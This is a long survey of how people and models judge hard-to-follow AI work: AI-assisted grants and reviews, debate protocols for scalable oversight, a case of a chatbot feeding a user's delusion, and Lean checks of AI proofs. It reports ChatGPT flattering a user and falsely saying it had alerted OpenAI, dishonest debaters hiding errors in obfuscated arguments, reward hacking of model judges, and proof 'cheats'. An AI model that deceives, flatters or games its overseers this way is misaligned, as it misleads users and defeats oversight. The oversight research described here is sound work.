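Evaluators do not always mark AI-assisted writing down. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined grant proposals from two large American universities, including those that failed. At the National Institutes of Health, a proposal with high AI involvement was about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than one with low involvement by the same investigator. The study found no clear difference at the National Science Foundation. The AI-assisted proposals also more closely resembled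 projects that the same agency had recently funded, so familiarity may have helped them more than obscurity. Like the studies of papers, this one shows only a correlation between AI use and success.

### Long words and expert readers

The Flesch score does not measure whether a reader can follow a text, and referees of the *Organization Science* report questioned whether it measures writing quality at all. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) examined 638,937 preprint abstracts and found that readability worsened faster after ChatGPT's release, mainly because words became longer. Sentence structure became simpler over the same period, with fewer phrases nested inside others. An abstract can therefore score worse without being harder for a specialist, who already knows long technical words such as "heteroskedasticity".

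The journal studies mostly test fluency, as Oppenheimer's experiments with needless synonyms did. Editors and reviewers are also better protected than most evaluators against mistaking difficult prose for competence, because they know their field, can often see that a long word adds nothing, and have read many other papers for comparison. In the experiments with irrelevant neuroscience, too, the people who gave it no extra credit were those with relevant expertise.

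Editors may not need specialist knowledge of the exact topic, though. At *Organization Science*, most rejections of heavily AI-written papers come at the first stage, where deputy editors work as generalists within a subfield and some handle over 250 manuscripts a year. They still know what a good management paper looks like, whereas a hired rater with ten minutes to judge a program in an unfamiliar style may not know what a good program looks like.

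Model judges seem to respond to complexity differently from experts. Kousha and Thelwall had three versions of ChatGPT score 99,277 articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research quality. They then compared the scores with the reading difficulty of the abstracts in 34 subject areas:

| Link between harder abstracts and scores | ChatGPT | Experts |
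|---|---|---|
| Harder abstracts scored higher | 23 areas | 9 areas |
| Harder abstracts scored lower | 1 area | 6 areas |
| No clear link | 10 areas | 19 areas |

In philosophy and in English literature, for example, the experts' scores fell as abstracts became harder.

The comparison favours the experts in two ways. ChatGPT saw only the title and abstract, so it had little besides wording to go on, while the experts assessed the article. The assessment's individual scores no longer exist, so Kousha and Thelwall gave each article the average for the department that submitted it, which weakens any link with a particular abstract. They checked this on samples of 500 articles in each of six health and life science areas, using Thelwall's own score for each article. In clinical medicine, the correlation with difficulty was 0.33 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for Thelwall. One person's scores are a narrow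 basis for a claim about experts, but ChatGPT's correlation was higher in all six areas.

AI models used as judges may not rate hard-to-read prose as difficult. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), six open models rated NeurIPS conference abstracts from after 2022 as more readable than earlier ones, while standard readability formulas showed a decline. A model could therefore give a complex abstract a high score because it rates the abstract as clear.

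*LLM-REVal* (2025) compared how language models and people judge whole papers. Model reviewers scored papers by language models above matched papers by people. The researchers showed the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps to annotators with graduate training in computer science, without saying who had written what. The annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%. Because the models were most one-sided on these pairs, people would probably agree with them more often on an ordinary pair.

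### Reviews that AI helped to write

By early 2026, more than 30% of the reviews at *Organization Science* contained some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each reviewer's usual habits. They estimated that a fully AI-written review would be 2.4 standard deviations harder to read than a human one, though about as long. It would also focus more on theory and less on data, by about a quarter of a standard deviation each. Heavily AI-written reviews covered a narrower range of concerns overall.

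This matters for oversight because an editor who relies on a review is also judging the reviewer. The AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper, and Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignored them or relied on the other reviewers. But the estimate is imprecise. Going from entirely human to entirely AI-written reviews could have lowered the chance of rejection by about 9 percentage points or raised it by about 15. It also doesn't test for an obscurity effect, in which editors would follow a reviewer's recommendation more closely when the review is hard to read.

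Sharma and colleagues found that reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards weak papers, no matter who wrote them. Reviews that the researchers generated entirely with AI were worse and barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Reviewers who used AI as an aid kept some of their own judgment.

More recent models do much better when someone sets them up for the task. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 papers for which a Harvard service had already paid experts to write careful reviews. GPT-5.5 and former journal editors judged the AI reviews better without knowing which reviews were AI-written. To check whether GPT-5.5 was just favouring another AI's style, they also had it judge human reviews rewritten in that style. They then checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found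 that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

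## Debates judged by people who cannot check the answer

In *debate*, a method of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge has to settle only the point in dispute, which may be easy to follow even if the full case for either answer is not. Similarly, an editor who cannot judge a paper alone can ask two referees and look at the points on which they disagree.

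### How one disputed step can settle a question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as a game. Two debaters see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A person then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, and training rewards a model for winning. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

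In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, prices, weather and much else. The debate follows a single line of argument, but if both sides chose their strongest reply at every turn, whoever wins the last point probably has the better case overall.

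Debate can save a judge a lot of work, as an example with prime numbers shows. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,499 primes up to a million, one more than there are, and the judge has no time to count them. The debater must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the two figures add up to the false total, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent points out which one. The debater then splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After 20 splits, a single number is left, and the two sides disagree about whether it is prime. The judge has checked 20 additions and one number instead of a million numbers. A dispute about the primes up to a trillion would take 40 splits.

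Arguments in words can narrow in the same way. Two debaters might disagree about a large code change until the only question left is which version of a library the company is running. The judge can look that up without reading the code. The prover-verifier game, by contrast, trains a model to make its whole solution easy to check.

Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle a large class of problems by judging a debate, if both debaters play perfectly. These problems include who wins a board game of limited length. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so always find any flaw. With real debaters, the method depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the researchers treat as a question for experiments.

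### Long arguments with one hidden error

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could think clearly but would struggle to answer the questions themselves. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, such as evading questions or using a word in two senses, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. But they had no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, their term for long arguments that contain a fatal error but no clue to where it is. Dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments.

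Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factors below some number X and none above. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, because reliably picking the false one would amount to factoring the number. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor.

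The trick also works without large numbers. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, since a true statement cannot imply a false one. The debater can then defend each claim with two more built in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

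When an argument of the same length is correct, a lying opponent can also say that it contains an error but that they can't tell where.

| | Argument with one error | Correct argument |
|---|---|---|
| False claims out of 1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| What the opponent says | There is an error, but I can't find it | There is an error, but I can't find it |
| Chance that 10 randomly chosen claims all prove true | 99% | 100% |
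| Chance that 900 randomly chosen claims all prove true | 12% | 100% |

If half of such arguments are faulty, checking ten claims and finding them all true raises the probability that the argument is correct from 50% to only 50.2%. Finding 900 true raises it to 89%, but by then the judge has done most of the checking that debate was supposed to spare them.

A judge who can check only a few claims in a long argument has two bad options. If the judge accepts such arguments, faulty ones will be approved too, and training will reward the model for writing them. If the judge rejects them, correct answers that need a long justification will be turned down, and these are often the answers people most need help with.

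A judge who is never impressed by difficulty still can't tell the two arguments apart, so this problem does not depend on an obscurity effect. But a judge who is impressed by long and intricate arguments will tend to accept them, which makes the dishonest strategy more effective. The argument is also hard to follow in an unusual way, because a layperson might understand any one of its claims but be unable to survey all 1,024.

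Judges could perhaps learn to recognise the RSA argument, since it is well known that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor proves little. Barnes and Christiano found no comparable sign of a faulty argument in physics. Honest physics arguments were also long. Two of their examples had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. By that stage the two sides might differ only over whether a claim was certain or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. However, the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the faulty arguments, so it is unclear how often an equally skilled opponent would fail to find them.

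An honest debater can't always avoid the problem by giving a short argument. Experts often have good reason to be confident because they have seen many similar cases, but they may need a very long argument to justify that confidence in steps a layperson can check.

### Estimating where the error might be

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different set of rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The critic no longer has to find the error, only to express the right amount of doubt. A debate runs as follows:

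1. The *prover* gives an answer and divides the case for it into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability looks wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that claim into smaller ones.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the new claims. If they don't fit its earlier estimate and the prover predicted the direction of the change, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the gap, and the estimator loses the same amount.
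5. They continue until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and that verdict decides the last reward.

Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false answer into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover must pick one claim, probably a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the error among ten more claims in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover gains very little, although nobody has found the error. The paper proves that, on average, an estimator can always limit a dishonest prover's gains in this way without using far more computing power than the prover.

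The estimator could use the same vagueness against a correct argument. If a proof has 12 necessary steps, a dishonest estimator can suggest that exactly one is wrong without saying which. Each step then gets a probability of about 92%, which is close to the truth, but the conclusion gets zero.

The researchers therefore guarantee success only for correct arguments that are *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance that any one of the smaller claims is wrong. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, however the errors are distributed,

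$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

The 12-step proof has a $\rho$ of 12, because a one-in-twelve chance of error in each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty. The paper's example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose eight of 12 studies are favourable. To remove the majority, an estimator has to cast doubt on two of the eight, which means lowering the probability of each favourable study by 25 percentage points, so $\rho$ is 4. An error that large is enough for the prover to exploit.

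Training also requires fewer debates when $\rho$ is lower. The number that developers must run before they get a useful signal grows roughly with $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With three rounds, $\rho^d$ is 64 for the drug studies and 1,728 for the proof.

The protocol rejects a correct argument if every way of dividing it up is unstable, so the judge's dilemma over long proofs remains, and the protocol errs on the side of caution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The prover must also know the answers to the smaller claims, and an honest expert with a good hunch may not know them.

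Even for stable arguments, the guarantee holds only on average. It implies that training will push the prover to answer nearly all questions correctly, but a judge may still be unable to tell who is right in a particular debate. The theory also treats people's verdicts on the simplest claims as the truth. If people tend to approve a claim because it sounds technical, the estimator will be rewarded for predicting that mistake. The researchers list systematic human error as an unsolved problem.

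The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused a mistake in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the July 2026 version, found and corrected the mistake. The corrected theorem still does not show whether real models will learn to play as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test with language models trained by reinforcement learning, using questions about long texts. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but report a failure, which they describe as a misalignment of incentives.

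### Experiments with human judges

The earliest large experiments did not support debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about stories of some 5,000 words. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with up to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story. Some saw both arguments and the quotations, some only the quotations, and some neither. The arguments did not help, as judges did best with the quotations alone. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they distrusted the arguments.

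Perhaps the two sides needed to answer each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, chose the 16 best of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges could also decline to answer. At first it paid them to answer if they were at least 60% sure, and later only if they were at least 75% sure. Their judgments after the second round were as follows:

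| Answer only if at least | Arguments shown | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no reliable difference under either rule. The researchers rated the arguments for correct answers better overall than those for wrong answers, but the difference evidently wasn't enough to help the judges.

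Debate did better when only the debaters could read the text. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. Khan and colleagues repeated this arrangement with AI debaters in 2024, and debate again improved human judges' accuracy substantially. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas a more persuasive consultant made them less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether or not it was right. This is good evidence that persuasive skill can help judges when each debater has an opponent, but it applies to disputes that a hidden text can settle, and most expert questions cannot be settled that way.

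Two more recent experiments used factual questions on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 to judge claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points overall, to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest and most varied experiment, which had 507 participants and covered ten little-known scientific and technological topics. One question was whether an aircraft accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in three turns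 of up to 100 words each, and each participant judged one debate.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote among several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |

The improvements in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant, but they are less impressive than they look because both groups started below the 50% expected from random guessing. More than half of the 16-point gain in the second row only brings people up to that level. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. After a debate, however, confident people were more often right. Across the debate groups, 61% of judgments were correct, compared with 74% among people who were at least 75% confident.

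None of these experiments varied how hard the arguments were to follow. Most kept the arguments short, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were difficult because the topics were unfamiliar, not because the reasoning was complex. The results therefore don't show whether a debater could win by being obscure. Researchers could test this by rewriting one side's argument in language that judges can't follow, keeping its content the same, and counting how often that side wins. They would need to do this for both the right and the wrong side, since obscurity might help a liar more than an honest debater. Two older studies cited by Parrish and colleagues provide an indirect hint, as they found that machine-written explanations improved people's performance only if they were not too complex.

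### When the judge is a weak model

Language models may struggle more than people do as judges. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. When they did not instruct the models to hold any particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but no other large commercial model improved significantly. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% before reading the debates to 47.5% afterward, which is no better than chance. It may have failed to follow the arguments, or followed them and found the false ones convincing.

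Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, also found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics problems only when the judge's ability was above a minimum level. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a related result by Engels and colleagues, who compared oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method became less successful as the system grew stronger.

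Debate can help with obscure answers only if the judge has a minimum level of ability. It reduces how much the judge has to follow, but the judge must still understand the disputed point and what each side says about it.

During training, debaters can learn which arguments fool a judge. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training models on mathematics problems with known answers, with another model as judge. When they rewarded a single model for pleasing the judge, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training through debate lessened the problem. This is the best evidence so far that an opponent can restrain a model learning to exploit its evaluator, though the judge was a machine and the answers could be checked.

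### Judging a model that is usually right

In a typical debate experiment, judges know that each answer is equally likely to be right. People who oversee a real system, however, usually know that it is right most of the time, so they have a good reason to accept an answer even when they can't follow it. This is an especially sensible use of the authority heuristic. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia and colleagues, AAAI 2026) examines how this affects oversight.

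The researchers first reanalysed the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which non-experts and an unreliable chatbot did better together than either did alone. In the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, participants exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the chatbot when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. The researchers suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

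Some invented numbers show how well that strategy can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses at the others, for a score of 47.5%. The chatbot is right 70% of the time, whatever the question. Together they score

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.70 = 0.79$$

The pair beats the chatbot by nine points, even though the person has not assessed any of the chatbot's arguments. The advantage shrinks to 0.6 points if the chatbot improves to 98%, and it disappears once the person has no information that the chatbot lacks.

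Conversation length is only indirect evidence for this explanation, because harder questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. The explanation also can't account for the results of the trial's other test, which was about long stories. Participants had no prior knowledge of the stories, and conversation length was unrelated to their accuracy, so that half of the original success still stands.

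Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants would have known the right one.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of GPT-3.5, which got three of the four (75%) right when asked directly. Half the participants also saw a one-turn debate, in which a model had written arguments for both answers. Participants got 55% right before they talked to GPT-3.5. Afterwards, those who had seen the debate got 73% right and the others 69%, both below the model's 75%. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

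The main experiment gave people much more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw an answer by GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%. They could have scored 75% by accepting every answer without doing any research.

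Research made participants more confident even in wrong answers. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. Their searches were often poorly targeted, and the lists did not help much. Experts who looked at the lists for questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Still, the participants' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

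One participant who struggled to understand a legal question wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided" because AI is right more often than not. The participant approved the answer because they trusted the model's record, not because the difficulty of the material made the answer seem more impressive.

The most encouraging result is in a longer version of the paper. In the preliminary experiment, people who had seen arguments for both answers were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer overall. Someone who started undecided would have ended up about 74% confident in it after seeing both arguments and 83% without them. Because the model was wrong on only one question in four, the benefit hardly showed in the overall score. But the questions a model gets wrong matter most for oversight, since an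 evaluator who approves every answer from a model that is right 99% of the time will score 99% without ever catching an error.

The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be replicated. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit with weak models as judges, but in that study the judges also became less accurate when the overseen model was right.

How people caught the errors is also less reassuring than the result itself. Across both groups, participants answered correctly 72 times when the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those conversations, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A more capable model would contradict itself less often, and a deceptive one would try not to.

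Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who only read the answer a leading model had chosen itself. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't fill that gap, because their consultant had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned it.

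## AI results in mathematics and physics that few people can follow

Researchers could count the judges' mistakes in the debate experiments because the questions had known answers. A new theorem can't be compared with a known answer, so whether anyone should believe it depends on who can check it and how. In four recent cases, the checks ranged from a layman asking a chatbot for reassurance to computers testing every step of a proof.

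### A layman and a chatbot

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a mathematical theory that could break encryption and make levitation possible (Hill and Freedman, 2025, *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*). Brooks had no history of mental illness. He spent nearly 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over about three weeks, and his health, work and family life suffered. He became convinced that he was under surveillance and contacted cybersecurity agencies.

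Brooks could not tell a new theory from text that looked like one, so he kept asking ChatGPT whether the discovery was real. It always reassured him. That reassurance would have been useful evidence only if ChatGPT was much less likely to give it about an empty theory. To use invented numbers, if a chatbot endorses 95% of sound theories and 90% of empty ones, its endorsement should raise someone's estimate that a theory is sound from 1% to about 1.1%. Asking again adds almost nothing, because the chatbot's tendency to endorse theories will probably lead to the same answer.

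ChatGPT also falsely told Brooks several times that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, discovered this when he analysed the full conversation, as Nolan (2025) reports in *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延* in Fortune's Chinese edition.

Brooks stopped believing in his discovery after Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him it was not real. He then confronted ChatGPT, which finally said that none of it was real, according to Michigan Public (2026). Brooks could not check Gemini's answer any better than ChatGPT's, so he was still relying on a chatbot's authority, although Gemini had not spent three weeks encouraging him. Another man, James, still thought he had to rescue his own chatbot when he read about Brooks in the newspaper and recognised that the same thing had happened to him.

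Someone who knows no mathematics can test a claim to have broken encryption. A friend could have encrypted a message without telling Brooks what it said, and Brooks could have tried to recover it with the formula. He could have checked this part of the theory easily, even though the theory was hard to follow, as long as he did not rely on the chatbot to report the result.

Brooks's inability to follow the mathematics probably left him more exposed, but constant encouragement is enough to explain why he believed in the mathematics. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates the start of the episode to 6 May, shortly after OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4o that had flattered its users. ChatGPT evidently still told people what they wanted to hear. Brooks has since sued OpenAI.

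### A physics paper that passed peer review

A physics paper built on an idea from GPT-5 passed peer review and appeared in *Physics Letters B* in late 2025 under the name of the physicist Steve Hsu. The paper is about whether certain changes to quantum mechanics would conflict with relativity. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim examined it and concluded that AI was now "contributing incorrect ideas to published physics papers".

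In his blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Peter Woit quotes Oppenheim and calls the paper nonsense. A commenter named Sabine thought this was harsh and not what Oppenheim had meant. Another commenter, Lars, defended the word, arguing that the paper sets out to show one thing but uses criteria for showing another.

If Lars is right, the calculation could be correct in every line but answer the wrong question, so a referee who checked only the algebra would find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the referee would have to know what each criterion is for and ask whether it fits the question. Even Oppenheim needed some time to see the problem, by Woit's account.

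Oppenheim expects more papers to pass peer review because they look technically correct, and more "results that look impressive because the formalism is sophisticated". He is predicting an obscurity effect among specialists. One paper cannot confirm it, since the formalism may have impressed the referees, or they may have missed the mismatch or not considered it a mistake. A third commenter, Gary Ruben, observed that Hsu had explained GPT-5's role in generating the research direction in a separate paper, while the main paper acknowledged only minor uses of AI. The referees may therefore have thought they were judging a human physicist's idea. If so, their approval does not show how experts treat work they know came from a machine.

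### Questions whose answers the graders knew

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians posted ten questions from their unpublished research as a test called First Proof. They had already solved all ten, but kept their solutions encrypted for about a week while AI developers tried to answer the questions.

OpenAI published its model's attempts and initially thought that six were probably correct. The answer to the second question turned out to be wrong, and OpenAI lowered its count to five after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians examined the proof. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia also attempted the questions. Most of the experts consulted accepted six of its proofs, but they disagreed about one of them.

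Knowing the answer helps a grader less with a proof than with a multiple-choice question. A model may reach the right conclusion by a method the grader has never considered, and the grader still has to check every step. Knowing that the conclusion is true may even make a gap in the argument easier to overlook. The mistake in OpenAI's second proof was found quickly, but specialists had only ten questions to look at.

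In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers at once. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that most of them were hard to read even for experts. By mid-November, OpenAI had retracted three of them because of a sign error. None of the three came with a proof that a computer could check.

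At least some of the difficulty was unnecessary. Lance Fortnow, who runs the Computational Complexity blog with Gasarch, asked Claude to rewrite the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in the theory of computation, and got a better-written version. A reader who mistook the original's obscurity for depth would have given the model credit for bad writing. The experts seem to have avoided that mistake, since Fortnow reports hearing complaints about how badly OpenAI had written the papers.

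### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The Riemann proof is written in Lean, where a small program called the *kernel* does the checking. The kernel accepts a step only if the rules allow it, so it rejects the proof if a sign error makes a step invalid.

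On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, accompanied by a proof of this kind. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any choice of values satisfies every condition in a logical formula. Each condition involves three variables that can be true or false. With $n$ variables, trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis held that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, so no method could do fundamentally better.

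OpenAI's algorithm solves the problem, apart from a smaller factor, in time

$$2^{O\left(n \cdot \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}$$

The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. For any proposed value of $c$, the algorithm therefore needs fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps once $n$ is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then, Anthropic had released its own paper, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof written for simplicity rather than for the fastest possible algorithm. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the argument. The Lean proof gave people a reason to believe the result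 before they could follow it, and the simpler proofs then let them see why it was true.

A person, like a computer, can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a handwritten proof until he felt sure of every line. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none to offer. With some other famous proofs, he gave up on full understanding and trusted the authors and the colleagues who had presumably read them. Mathematicians accepted results they could not follow long before AI produced any.

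### Whether the statement means what it should

A proof checker compares a proof with a statement written in code. It cannot tell whether the code expresses the theorem that people have in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns powers of whole numbers, and a programmer might write it as follows:

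$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n:\quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. It therefore has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If a theorem's conditions contradict each other, nothing can satisfy them, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

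Someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics can usually spot such slips in a short statement, but some statements are themselves hard to follow. The AI company Axiom has announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical objects. Stating the theorem takes around 5,600 lines of definitions, within a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem from them.

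The code may also prove less than the paper claims. About 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October came with code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that a computer had checked the whole paper.

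A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true even when the accompanying paper gives a faulty argument for it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. A faulty written argument does not harm someone who relies only on the theorem, but it could mislead a student who learns the method from the paper.

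In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider compares the Lean code with the claim that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the paper's, but Szeider confirms that its statement correctly expresses the intended result and that the slower algorithm is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

Szeider also calculated that even the fastest version of the paper's algorithm tries every combination when the formula has fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the conditions in the formula). No computer could store a formula that large, so the algorithm is useless in practice. The threshold is this high because the fraction in the exponent shrinks so slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when there are $2^{64}$ variables and still 0.5 when there are $2^{256}$.

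The result matters instead because researchers had shown that many other problems must be hard if the hypothesis is true, and those arguments no longer prove anything. Fortnow points out that the problems may still be hard, and the algorithm gives nothing new for well-known ones such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A proof checker doesn't assess a theorem's importance, so people have to work out these consequences themselves.

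### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis, by contrast, is easy to state, and its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Experts had vetted that statement before Alpöge released the proof, so they could be sure what the 17 million lines proved without reading them.

AI-written code may contain what Terence Tao calls "cheats", such as an extra axiom that assumes what the proof is supposed to show. In August, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean proofs in *Palomar*, partly because non-experts find it hard to check for them. Lean itself has had a bug that undermined its guarantee, and an AI trained to get proofs accepted might find and exploit another. The Lean and Mathlib communities explain how they dealt with most of these possibilities. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes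 a separate check that he ran at the University of Waterloo with the help of Claude Code.

| Possible problem | How people ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| The proof relies on a hidden assumption | Rubinstein found that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms |
| A bug in Lean lets a false step through | Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted the proof |
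| The checkers have faults of their own | Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, if standard set theory is sound |
| Malicious code interferes with the check | The checkers ran on an exported copy that contained the proof but could not run any code |

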